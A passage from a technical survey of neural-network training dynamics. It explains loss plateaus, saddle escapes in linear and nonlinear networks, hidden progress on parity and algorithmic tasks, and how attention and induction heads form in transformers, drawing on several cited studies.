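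$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \big(b\cdot\nabla L(x)\big)\,\big(b\cdot\Delta\theta\big) + \text{a correction for curvature}$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights. If the weights move 0.1 along a direction in which an example's loss slopes down at a rate of 2, the method attributes a fall of 0.2 to that movement. Adding up these amounts over time gives one curve per example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar curves and leaves out those that fit no group.

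Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on the three-digit addition task mentioned earlier, using a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters. When they grouped the output digits by their ordinary loss curves, digits that required a carry made up at most 51 per cent of any group. That is barely informative, because nearly half of the tens and hundreds digits in random sums require a carry anyway. An older method that divides the loss among individual weights reached 79 per cent. With POLCA, the best group was 97 per cent carries and contained about three quarters of all the carries assigned to any group.

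This comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it produces a new set of groups for each of up to 50 directions, and the figure is for the best one. Random directions also produced a group with 90 per cent carries. The choice of directions affected the timing more. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the term "hidden breakthroughs" for groups whose curves accelerated most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened. These made up 36 per cent of the groups with POLCA, 3 per cent with random directions and none with ordinary loss curves. But every curve has a point of sharpest acceleration, and the definition sets no minimum size, so the count does not show how large these changes were.

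They next trained a 40-million-parameter transformer on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical pattern could describe. One group involved predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, movement that lowered the loss on one group tended to raise it on another, so much of the change could cancel in an average. One of these groups contained noun phrases that restate the noun before them, and the other contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

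The English groups are harder to check than the arithmetic ones. In arithmetic, the researchers knew exactly which digits needed a carry, but they labelled the English groups using parts of speech and the ten examples closest to the centre of each group. This labelling would miss skills that do not follow a simple grammatical pattern.

It is also unclear whether a sudden change along one direction means the model has gained a capability. In the parity experiment, the loss on each task did drop suddenly, so a test of that task would have shown the improvement. In the English experiment, the ordinary loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth while the part assigned to one direction changed suddenly, because movement in other directions offset the change. The sudden change may therefore reflect one contribution to a skill the model was acquiring gradually.

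Researchers can't yet use POLCA to predict a drop during training either, because it chooses its directions from checkpoints across the whole run and groups completed curves. It also needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on small models. They expect that larger models would require fewer checkpoints and directions that take less compute to find, and that these changes would make the groups harder to detect.

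## Whether nonlinear networks behave the same way

Although the exact formulas for deep linear networks do not apply to nonlinear ones, much of the mechanism carries over. Nonlinear networks also have saddle points, and their features can change a great deal while the loss stays flat. But their plateaus can have causes not found in linear networks, and some never end in a drop in loss.

### Small networks inside large ones

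The most general account of these plateaus comes from Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They write one layer of a network as a sum over its units:

$$f(x) = g_{\text{out}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{H} \phi\big(g_{\text{in}}(x);\,u_i\big)\,v_i\right)$$

The weights into unit $i$ are $u_i$, the weights out of it are $v_i$, and $\phi$ is the unit's response. The functions $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ represent the layers before and after. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that an image network slides across a picture) or an attention head (the part of a transformer that selects which other tokens to draw on).

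Suppose a network with one unit has trained until its gradient is zero. If we add a copy of the unit and split the original outgoing weight between the two, for example 30 per cent to one and 70 per cent to the other, the wider network computes the same function. Its gradient is also zero, because each component is equal or proportional to one that was zero in the narrow network. The same is true if the new unit's weights are all zero instead, provided that a unit with zero incoming weights outputs zero.

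Some kinds of unit allow more ways to do this. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the new unit's incoming weights can be any positive multiple of the old unit's. With linear units, they can be any combination of the other units' weights. Every point where a narrow network would stop training therefore reappears in all wider networks of the same design. If the narrow network could not fit the data, these points are saddles in deep linear networks and, under mild conditions, in nonlinear ones too.

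Zhang and colleagues also found paths between the saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical, and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. A unit with zero weights likewise stays at zero. If a network at a saddle breaks exactly one such constraint, it gains one effective unit and moves towards a saddle of the next size up. This adds one rank to a linear network, one kink to the function a ReLU network computes, or one head to an attention layer.

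These proofs cover fully connected, convolutional and attention layers in networks of any depth. They show that the saddles and the paths exist, but not that training follows the paths, since random starting weights satisfy none of the constraints exactly. Zhang and colleagues argue, partly heuristically, that training stays close to the paths, but only for two-layer networks whose units respond linearly or quadratically to their incoming weights. For other designs they rely on simulations. In six small networks, including ReLU, convolutional and attention networks, the loss leveled off while the network computed a function that a single unit could have computed, then fell as the network came to use two units.

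### Plateaus from the data and plateaus from the starting weights

The plateaus in the two analyzed cases have different causes. With linear units, they come from the data, because the weights for stronger modes grow faster. If the starting weights have size $\varepsilon$ and the two largest strengths are $s_1$ and $s_2$, then when the weights for the first mode reach a size of about one, those for the second are still only about $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$. For strengths of 2 and 1 and starting weights of 0.001, that is about 0.03.

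With quadratic units, the cause is the starting weights. The simplest equation of this kind is $dv/dt = v^2$, whose solution is

$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}$$

Suppose two units undergo quadratic growth, one starting at 0.01 and the other at 0.008. At time 99, the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.04. Under exponential growth, the ratio between them would stay the same, so the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. Quadratic growth turns a small random advantage into a large one, so the units grow large one at a time even if nothing in the data causes this.

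Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction on linear networks and on linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention whose response is quadratic because it multiplies two sets of incoming weights. Adding hidden units to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. When they made all the mode strengths equal, the linear network kept only its initial plateau, while the attention network still learned in steps. The timing of the loss drops in such an attention network therefore depends partly on the random seed, so an observer could not work it out from the data alone.

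A linear network also went through plateaus without starting near a saddle. It began with large, low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance. Its loss fell immediately and plateaued only afterward, so a fast initial drop does not rule out a long plateau later.

The account does not cover every nonlinear network. In a tanh network with small starting weights, all the units first line up in one direction, as in a linear network. But once the weights grow, tanh units with proportional weights no longer act as a single unit, so nothing keeps the network on a path to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks do not generally move from saddle to saddle. Saxe and colleagues did train a tanh network that learned one mode after another, but on a task that a linear network could also solve.

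It is also unknown whether the list of saddles is complete. If it is, then at every plateau at a stationary point, the network would be computing something a narrower network could compute. But particular data sets might add saddles that are not on the list.

A similar loss curve can come from a different process. In *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), physicists fitted a neural network to data on the structure of the proton. With small starting weights, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, much as in a deep linear network. But there was only one plateau, during which the network acted as a linear model. The loss dropped when the hidden units saturated and the network stopped acting as a linear model. The physicists could distinguish this process from that of a deep linear network by examining the tangent kernel together with the loss.

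### How long a deep nonlinear network waits

Zhang and colleagues do not say how long the first plateau lasts in a deep nonlinear network. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, answer this for networks with one output and a smooth nonlinearity that is approximately linear near zero, such as tanh. They suppose that the first $r$ layers start with small weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the rest with weights of ordinary size. The time to leave the first saddle under gradient flow is then proportional to

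$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=1), \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \ (r=2), \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}\ \ (r\ge 3)$$

These are the growth rates of a deep linear network, except that the number of small layers replaces the total number of layers. In a ten-layer network, shrinking the small layers' weights tenfold adds a fixed amount to the wait if there are two small layers, but makes the wait a hundred times longer if there are four. $\Gamma$ is the length of the vector whose entries are the average products of the correct answer and each input, so anyone with the training data can calculate it.

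The proof depends on how evenly the layers grow. With a nonlinearity $\sigma$, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers is no longer constant, but changes at a rate that depends on $z\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the input to a hidden unit. For tanh, this expression is about $-\tfrac23 z^3$ for small $z$, which is less than a thousandth in magnitude when $z$ is 0.1. The hidden activities are small throughout the plateau, so the small layers grow together almost as they would in a linear network.

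Rawal and DeWeese checked the formula on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They set the unknown constant from a single MNIST condition, then used it to predict the escape times for other starting scales, other targets and the photographs. The predictions agreed closely with the observed times, and also held with ordinary gradient descent and with small random batches.

When the correct answer is a sum of several nonlinear functions, each depending on a different input direction, these modes all begin to grow together, in fixed proportions, and the network leaves the saddle once. This differs from the usual picture of deep linear networks, where modes are learned one by one. The modes grow together because, near the saddle, the network responds only to the linear part of each function, and with one output these parts add up to a single vector.

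The contributions can therefore cancel. With whitened inputs, two equally strong modes at right angles give a vector 1.41 times as long as either alone. At 170 degrees, the factor is only 0.17, and the wait is about eight times as long as at right angles. In experiments with several input distributions and arrangements of the modes, $\Gamma$ predicted escape times with an average error of about 1 per cent. Measures that ignored the angles were wrong by 38 to 49 per cent.

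The network escapes only once because it has one output, not because it is nonlinear. A linear network with one output also has only one mode, because its input-output correlation matrix has a single row. Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether a nonlinear network with many outputs would escape in stages.

Their theory also covers only the first escape. With whitened inputs, growth along that single direction can remove only the part of the loss that a linear function could remove. The remaining loss may cause further plateaus, and Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, describe how. They consider a wide two-layer network with one output, where the target is a nonlinear function of one input direction and the output layer learns much faster than the first. In their scenario, the network learns the linear part of the function, then the quadratic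 part, then the cubic part, with a plateau before each. They prove this in special cases and support it with heuristic arguments and simulations in others. These stages don't come from separate singular values in the data, which are the only source of stages in a two-layer linear network that starts near zero.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

Rawal and DeWeese's theory does not cover ReLU, because ReLU has a corner at zero and so has no linear approximation there. But in an $L$-layer ReLU network without biases (constants added to each unit's input), multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* uses this to separate the direction of the weights from their overall size while the outputs are tiny. The direction settles first, and the size then grows rapidly along it. As in silent alignment,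 shrinking all the initial weights by the same factor does not change the path the direction takes.

In the fastest of these escape directions, the layers near the output are nearly rank one, as they would be in a linear network. The proven lower bound on the ratio between a layer's largest singular value and its second largest grows only as the fourth root of the layer's position, so the bound is twice as large for a layer sixteen times deeper in the network.

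Layers near the input can behave differently. The researchers placed eight points evenly around a circle, with correct answers alternating between 1 and −1, and studied a three-layer network. If every layer must have rank one, the fastest escape speed is 0.414. Allowing rank two in the first layer raises it to at least 0.5, and wider networks were more likely to find a direction this fast. So the first layer of a ReLU network does not always learn one pattern at a time, even at the first saddle.

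On MNIST, a six-layer ReLU network went through two clear plateaus. One singular value stood out in each layer after the first drop, and a second appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct than in a four-layer network, which suggests that small starting weights may produce clear steps only if the network is also deep. The rest of the sequence is a conjecture, because there is no proof that gradient descent finds the fastest direction or that the layers keep their low rank until the next saddle.

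### Plateaus with no drop at the end

A deep linear network on a plateau above its lowest loss will almost always improve eventually, but a nonlinear network may never improve. The simplest case in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) has one ReLU unit and two training examples that point in roughly opposite directions. If the unit starts inactive on the first example, that example contributes no gradient. Fitting the second example leaves the unit inactive on the first, so the loss levels off permanently above zero. In larger networks, a ReLU unit can be inactive on every possible input. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) uses such dead units to prove that standard training methods can fail to reach the lowest possible loss.

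A unit's nonlinearity can also lack a component that the task needs. ReLU equals $\tfrac12(z + |z|)$, so the only part of it that changes sign with its input is the linear term $z/2$. A two-layer ReLU network without biases can therefore never learn the cubic part of a function, however long it trains. Berthier and colleagues prove more generally, for their setting, that the loss stays above a positive value forever if the function being learned contains a component of a degree that the nonlinearity lacks.

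Copied units can cause the same problem. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden neurons, no biases and a single output until they converged. Depending on the network, 10 to 30 per cent of random starts ended with two or more neurons sharing the same incoming weights. These networks computed exactly what a smaller network could compute, and small disturbances did not dislodge them. Copied-unit solutions are usually saddles, but on some segments of this family, training from any nearby point leads back to the segment. Adding biases removed almost all of these traps, so they may be rare in practice.

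However, Martinelli and colleagues often found another kind of flat region, which they call a channel to infinity, including in networks with biases and several hidden layers. In these channels, the incoming weights of two neurons converge while their outgoing weights diverge to plus and minus infinity. The difference between the two neurons' outputs, scaled by these growing weights, approaches a derivative, as $[\sigma(z+h)-\sigma(z-h)]/(2h)$ does when $h$ shrinks. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the channel looks like an ordinary minimum, and the final losses were similar to those of ordinary minima. Movement in the weights during a plateau is therefore weak evidence that a drop is coming.

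Such traps also occur in networks with more than a handful of neurons. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks with high-dimensional inputs. Failed runs got stuck at a few distinct loss levels, which matched those the theory predicts for bad local minima. Extra hidden units helped ordinary training avoid these minima.

Refitting the output layer on the training data can help distinguish a permanent plateau from latent progress. With squared error, the loss is convex in the output weights, so wherever the gradient is zero, the output layer is already optimal for its features and refitting it doesn't reduce the loss. This is also true exactly at a saddle, but a real run only passes near the saddle, where there may already be weak features for the next drop in loss that a refit could use.

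A drop in training loss after a plateau may not bring a new ability. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a small network trained on 100 examples left its first plateau and slowed again near the best solution. When the training answers contained random errors, the network later left this region to fit those errors, and its performance on new data got worse.

### Hidden progress on parity

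The first well-known evidence of hidden progress in nonlinear networks came from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks to compute the parity of a few bits among many. Each input is a list of $n$ values of 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ matter. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a set with only two of the right bits predicts the answer no better than chance.

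No single bit is correlated with the answer, so Rawal and DeWeese's $\Gamma$ is zero and their formula gives no escape time. Barak and colleagues still found that many kinds of network learned the task. They tested 15 configurations on up to 30 bits, with two to four relevant bits, and each configuration reached perfect accuracy in at least a fifth of its runs at a suitable learning rate. Most showed no visible progress for a long time, then improved rapidly. Two wide networks with a polynomial nonlinearity had no plateau, so the plateau is not a property of the task alone.

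Barak and colleagues conclude that the gradient contains a small but consistent signal in favour of the relevant bits, and that training amplifies it throughout the plateau. If training instead wandered at random until it happened on the right bits, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on the random batches that followed.

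They proved this for an idealised network that multiplies $k$ linear functions together. Each function takes a separate group of inputs containing one relevant bit. While the output is small, the gradient for a relevant weight is the product of the other $k-1$ relevant weights. One mode in a linear network with $k$ layers follows the same equation. The irrelevant weights receive almost no gradient.

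Suppose there are three relevant bits, each in a group of 1,000 inputs, and all weights start equally small. Halfway through the wait, the relevant weights have only doubled, and the 999 other weights in each group still largely determine the output. Solving the equation shows that accuracy first reaches 51 per cent after about 91 per cent of the wait. In the general theorem, the share of time gradient flow spends with an error rate of at least 49 per cent approaches 100 per cent as the number of bits grows. A test that ignored the size of the outputs would therefore detect almost no early learning here, although it can in a linear network with few inputs.

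### Kumar's theorem and experiments

Barak and colleagues showed that relevant weights grow during a plateau. Kumar asked whether a network can find every relevant input direction while its loss is still high, and whether its features are already useful for prediction at that point. Kumar's main theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained on a sum of $r$ functions that each depend on one direction. The simplest such function is the cubic $(z^3-3z)/\sqrt6$.

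Kumar measures alignment by how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in the input. Averaging this sensitivity over all inputs gives the $r$ input directions that affect the output most. The alignment score is the squared cosine of the largest angle between these directions and the correct ones, so it is high only if the network has found all of the correct directions. Multiplying the output by a constant does not change the score. For the refit, Kumar rescales the features and applies the same limit on the output weights at every checkpoint.

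According to the theorem, three things happen in the same run with high probability:

- At a checkpoint on the plateau, alignment has risen by at least 0.5.
- At the same checkpoint, the refit error has fallen by more than 0.399, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.
- The network's own loss later falls below every value it had on the plateau.

The conditions are restrictive. Inputs must be normally distributed, and training must use the exact average gradient over all possible inputs. The functions must come from a narrow family related to the cubic and have nearly equal weight in the sum. The starting weights may need to be exponentially small, and the required width can be very large. Kumar presents these conditions as sufficient for the effect, but does not estimate what width or amount of data would be enough in practice. The theorem also guarantees only a tiny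 eventual fall in loss, about 0.00000004 for a single cubic according to its formula.

The experiments are less restricted than the theorem, though they still use exact averages. Kumar trained networks with 16 inputs and 32 hidden units on 21 functions of two input directions, with fifty random starts for each. In the example at the beginning, alignment became almost perfect within 200 updates while the loss stayed near one. The correct answer in that example was one input multiplied by a smooth, ReLU-like function of another. The theorem doesn't cover this function, which multiplies two inputs together instead of adding separate functions of each, so the result is evidence that the effect is broader than the proof.

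The refit error was still 0.455 at update 200, so the features were far from sufficient for the task. The error did not fall steadily, and the averages do not show that every run improved on both measures at once. The hidden units had learned the correct two-dimensional plane, but many responded to a mixture of the two inputs, so someone looking for a single unit that represented each input could have missed the progress.

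In further runs with 64 inputs and 256 hidden units, networks found up to 16 relevant directions before their loss began to fall.

Kumar also studied SwiGLU, a gated unit common in language models, which multiplies a smooth switch by a second, linear response to the input. For a broad class of functions, if the starting weights are small enough, the direction to which the network is most sensitive can come arbitrarily close to the relevant ones while the loss barely moves. When there are several relevant directions, this does not show that the network has found them all. For a single cubic function with 16 inputs and 153 units, in the limit as the starting weights go to zero, there is a probability of about 95 per cent or more that alignment rises by at least 0.5 and the refit error falls by at least 0.7. The refit puts no limit on the output weights, which may have to be enormous. Kumar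 has not proved that the loss of a SwiGLU network falls afterwards.

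## What happens during plateaus in transformers

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens and uses attention heads to move information between them. For each token, a head scores how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into weights, and passes on a weighted average of information from those earlier tokens. The head computes the scores using the product of two learned matrices, the query and the key, and two other matrices determine what it passes on.

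As in a deep linear network, these matrices depend on one another. A head that passes on the right kind of information helps little while it attends to the wrong tokens. In several studies of plateaus in transformers, learning which tokens to attend to was the slow part.

### Repeated answers and near-parallel states

Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16 random numbers between 1 and 16. The first of its 16 answers had to be a copy of the first number, and each of the others had to be the remainder when a sum of neighbouring numbers was divided by 17. The loss levelled off once the network had learned to copy the first number.

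On the other 15 answers, the network mostly repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its answers matched the next one, compared with about 6 per cent in a correct solution. Its internal states at those positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction). This similarity was absent at the start of training and arose in the attention layer. An attention head that has not yet learned which positions to attend to probably passes much the same mixture to every position.

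The share of the head's attention on the relevant numbers was already rising while the loss was flat, and it went from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. As it rose during the plateau, the answers became less repetitive and the internal states less similar. Someone who counted repeated answers could therefore have seen some of this progress without looking inside the network, even though most of the answers were still wrong.

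Gopalani and Hu then tested whether attention was slowing the network's learning by multiplying the head's weights on the relevant numbers by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the first step shortened the plateau, and the similarity between states peaked briefly at about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer.

In another experiment, the researchers took the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions) and the query and key matrices from a finished run, froze them, and trained the rest of the network from scratch. The plateau almost disappeared. Supplying the finished feedforward layer, which processes each position separately, did not have this effect, nor did supplying the finished embeddings without the query and key matrices.

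These experiments are good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but each one gave the network part of the solution. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is so slow to learn. One possible cause was softmax, the standard operation that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one, because its gradients can become very small. But the plateau also occurred in their main experiments, which left out softmax, although it lasted longer when they put softmax back.

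Networks learned different partial solutions on other tasks. A network adding numbers of up to four digits first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. A network trained to rearrange a list first wrote the right numbers in the wrong order. When the task was to repeat the first number 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, so repetition may dominate early training because it is easy to learn.

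Gopalani and Hu also looked for these signs in Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They had the models answer 100 science questions and measured how similar the internal states were across the eight tokens of each answer. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers were a single token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to 0.43 at step 600.

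This confirms that repetition and near-parallel states occur early in the training of real language models, but not the more important finding that attention improves while the loss is flat. Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern to measure progress against, and a language model's loss usually falls steeply in the first few hundred training steps.

### Quiet features in algorithmic tasks

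A rising attention score shows that a network is getting closer to a solution, but not that it already computes anything useful. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked directly for the intermediate results. They trained 18,544 transformers on ten tasks with well-known algorithms, including binary addition and multiplication, searching a graph, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. No network saw a training example twice.

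On six tasks, the lowest loss reached with a given amount of compute, plotted against compute, had a slow phase followed by a fast one. In four of these tasks, including addition, the loss was roughly constant during the slow phase. In the other two, multiplication and breadth-first search (which visits the points of a graph in order of distance from a starting point), it fell gradually before it fell steeply. These curves compare separate networks, each trained with its own compute budget, but the loss also dropped abruptly within single training runs.

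The researchers then trained linear probes to read intermediate results from the networks' internal states. They used 10,000 new examples for each probe and compared the results with probes on untrained networks, a control that guards against the trap described earlier. They use the name "quiet features" for intermediate results that became readable before the loss began its steep fall:

- in addition and multiplication, the carry, first for the early digits;
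- in breadth-first search, the queue of points still to be explored, first for the later positions;
- in the largest-sum task, whether the previous number was negative.

Other results, including the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers ending at the current one, became readable only while the loss was falling or afterwards.

Binary addition shows how a network can compute something correctly and barely lower its loss. Each digit of the sum except the last is 1 when an odd number of these three bits are 1: the two input bits at that position and the carry from the position before. If either input bit is unknown, the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even when the carry is known. A network that computed the carry into each position, but had no information about the two input bits there, would therefore have to guess every digit except the last, which is itself a carry. In 16-bit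 addition, computing the carries would lower the loss by only about 6 per cent.

Naidu and colleagues suggest that this all-or-nothing quality is one reason for the slow phase. The difficulty is the same as in Barak and colleagues' parity task, except that here the network has to compute one of the bits.

To find out whether the networks relied on the quiet features, they removed them. A linear probe computes $w^{T}x + b$ from an internal state $x$, and a result of zero means that it considers both values of the feature equally likely. They moved each state by the smallest distance that made the result zero:

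$$x^* = x - \frac{w^{T}x + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

They then measured how much more accuracy fell than when they removed a random direction.

| Task and input size | Feature removed | Extra change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
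| Addition, 32 bits | next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | next bit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | whether the previous number was negative | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | queue | −43.6 |

Removing the carry did serious damage in every case. Removing the next input bit had erratic effects, which suggests that a probe can find a direction that contains the information but that the network does not depend on, perhaps because the network stores another copy elsewhere.

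The timing of the removals also limits what they prove. An earlier version of *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss on addition was below one billionth before removal, so these networks had already mastered the task. The removals therefore show that a finished network needs its carries, but not that it uses the same ones it learned during the slow phase. There is some reason to doubt that it does. Many quiet features became harder to read again in networks trained with more compute, possibly because those networks had switched to another way of representing them.

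Even so, this is stronger evidence of latent progress than a rising attention score. The networks were computing identifiable parts of the algorithm better than chance when their loss had hardly moved, although they still could not do the addition.

### Capabilities that arrive at random times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how capabilities arise in language models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000.

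The researchers tested four simple capabilities with one prompt each. In the copying test, the model saw a string of digits and then the same string again without its last digit, which it had to supply. In the other tests, it had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and finish a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. They counted a capability as present once the model's most likely next token was correct.

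Runs of the same size learned the same capability at very different steps. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, while all ten runs at each size did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. This plateau was in the model's performance on one prompt, not in its training loss, so it is an example of a breakthrough that averaging hides.

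To see what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight it gave to each token. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier model, replacing only one head's pattern with the recorded one. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct answer. They excluded heads whose main change was increased attention to the first token, which is common in transformers and has no obvious connection to these tasks.

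Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and the earlier model then produced the answer it had previously missed. Replacing the patterns of fewer heads had less effect, so the change was spread over several heads with complementary roles. In the copying test, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and copying required both heads.

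### What the patch may have supplied

This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can have more than latent progress before it passes a test. Naidu and colleagues had to train a probe to find a carry, and the probe's success did not change what the network could do. This experiment involved no further training and measured the model's own answer. All the weights came from a checkpoint that failed the test, so that checkpoint could already do everything the task required except attend to the right positions.

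But attending to the right name may be most of the task. In the sentence with two names, the earlier model's last token gave considerable weight to "John", the wrong name, while the later model's gave most of its weight to "Mary", the right one. A patch that moves attention from John to Mary therefore nearly supplies the answer. The earlier model only had to repeat the name that the patch pointed to, which takes much less ability than working out which name is needed.

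In one of the same study's synthetic tasks, a one-layer transformer saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each determined by whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. It learned the output bits one at a time, in sudden drops in the loss. In the drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads became focused on the relevant bits at the same time. When the researchers biased every head towards the correct bits from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The bias removed the need to search among the 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16. With eight relevant bits, there are 12,870 ways, and the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias but needed fewer than 1,000 with it. Because the bias identified the relevant bits for the network, the faster learning is not evidence that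 the network had already found them without it.

The patch in the language models also came from a later checkpoint, so someone who had only the earlier one could not have made it. This matters if the worry is that an outsider might draw out a dangerous capability. The two checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment does not show how long the rest of the mechanism had been in place. Patching the same patterns into much earlier checkpoints would help answer that.

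It is also unclear how well one prompt represents a capability. Baherwani and colleagues found that models began to succeed on different prompts for the same task at different times, which made the important heads harder to identify. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads chosen for two copying prompts shared on average 23 per cent of their combined members, compared with about 5 per cent for sets chosen at random. In one run the figure was under 7 per cent. They chose the heads and measured the patch's effect using the same prompt, so the patch probably looks somewhat more effective than it would on a new prompt.

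A fairer test would limit the help to what someone could find without the later model. Researchers could, for example, fine-tune the earlier checkpoint on a handful of examples and use Donoway and colleagues' measure to estimate how much information it had to absorb. If it needed very little, the capability was already there to be drawn out. So far, the patching results show only that these models had most of the parts before they passed, but still lacked the choice of where to attend.

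### Sharp changes from gradual parts

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found that jumps like the ones in these studies can happen without any component inside the network changing suddenly. They studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

In one experiment, researchers trained two-layer transformers on short sequences. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same kind as one of the first two, for which the network had to give the matching label. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorizing them would not help. The network first reached a plateau at 50 per cent accuracy, where it gave equal weight to the two labels in the sequence and ignored the other three possible ones. Then its loss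 dropped sharply and its accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

By that point, several heads in the second layer performed the same function. The strongest head alone gave about 98 per cent accuracy, as did all the others combined. Barez and colleagues interpret this as a sharp transition produced by the combined contributions of many heads that each improve gradually.

However, addition cannot fully explain the sudden drop in loss, because a sum of gradual curves is also gradual unless something later in the network acts like a threshold. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one active head in the second layer. The loss still fell suddenly, though later, so extra heads speed up learning but are not needed for the sudden drop.

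To find its source, they held parts of the computation at their correct values throughout training and watched how the network learned the rest. The task has three parts:

- a head in the first layer attaches each image to the label that follows it;
- the induction head matches the new image to the earlier one;
- it copies the label to the output.

With one induction head and nothing held fixed, the drop took about 200,000 training steps. With the first part supplied, it took about 75,000. With the first two parts supplied, the loss declined smoothly from the start, with no sudden drop. Supplying the first and third parts also gave a nearly smooth decline.

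Each part thus improves gradually on its own, and the plateau appears when the network has to learn the parts together. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that fits the product of three vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If two are held at their final values, the third approaches its final value along a simple exponential curve. If the model has to learn all three, the loss plateaus near a saddle point and then drops suddenly. The same mechanism produces plateaus in a three-layer linear network.

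The three parts also responded differently to the data. Using more kinds of image slowed the matching but not the copying, and using more labels did the reverse. Either change delayed the drop in loss. Someone tracking only one part could therefore see it finish early and still not know when the loss would fall.

### Saddle escapes or lookalikes

Mathematicians have shown that simplified transformers pass near saddle points. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a one-layer transformer without feedforward layers. In its training data, the next token either repeats the current one or comes from a fixed distribution in which one token is more common than the rest. When training starts from tiny weights, the embeddings and the output matrix grow first, while the query and key matrices hardly change. Training then approaches a point where the network gives each token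 a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of the preceding tokens.

Chen and colleagues proved that this point is a saddle and that the way out lies in the attention weights. Let $q$ and $k$ be the parts of the query and key weights along the relevant direction. Near the saddle, they obey

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = c\,k, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = c\,q$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the data. These are the equations for the two weights of a mode at the start of a two-layer linear network's plateau, with $c$ in place of $s/\tau$. Attention therefore grows exponentially in the same way.

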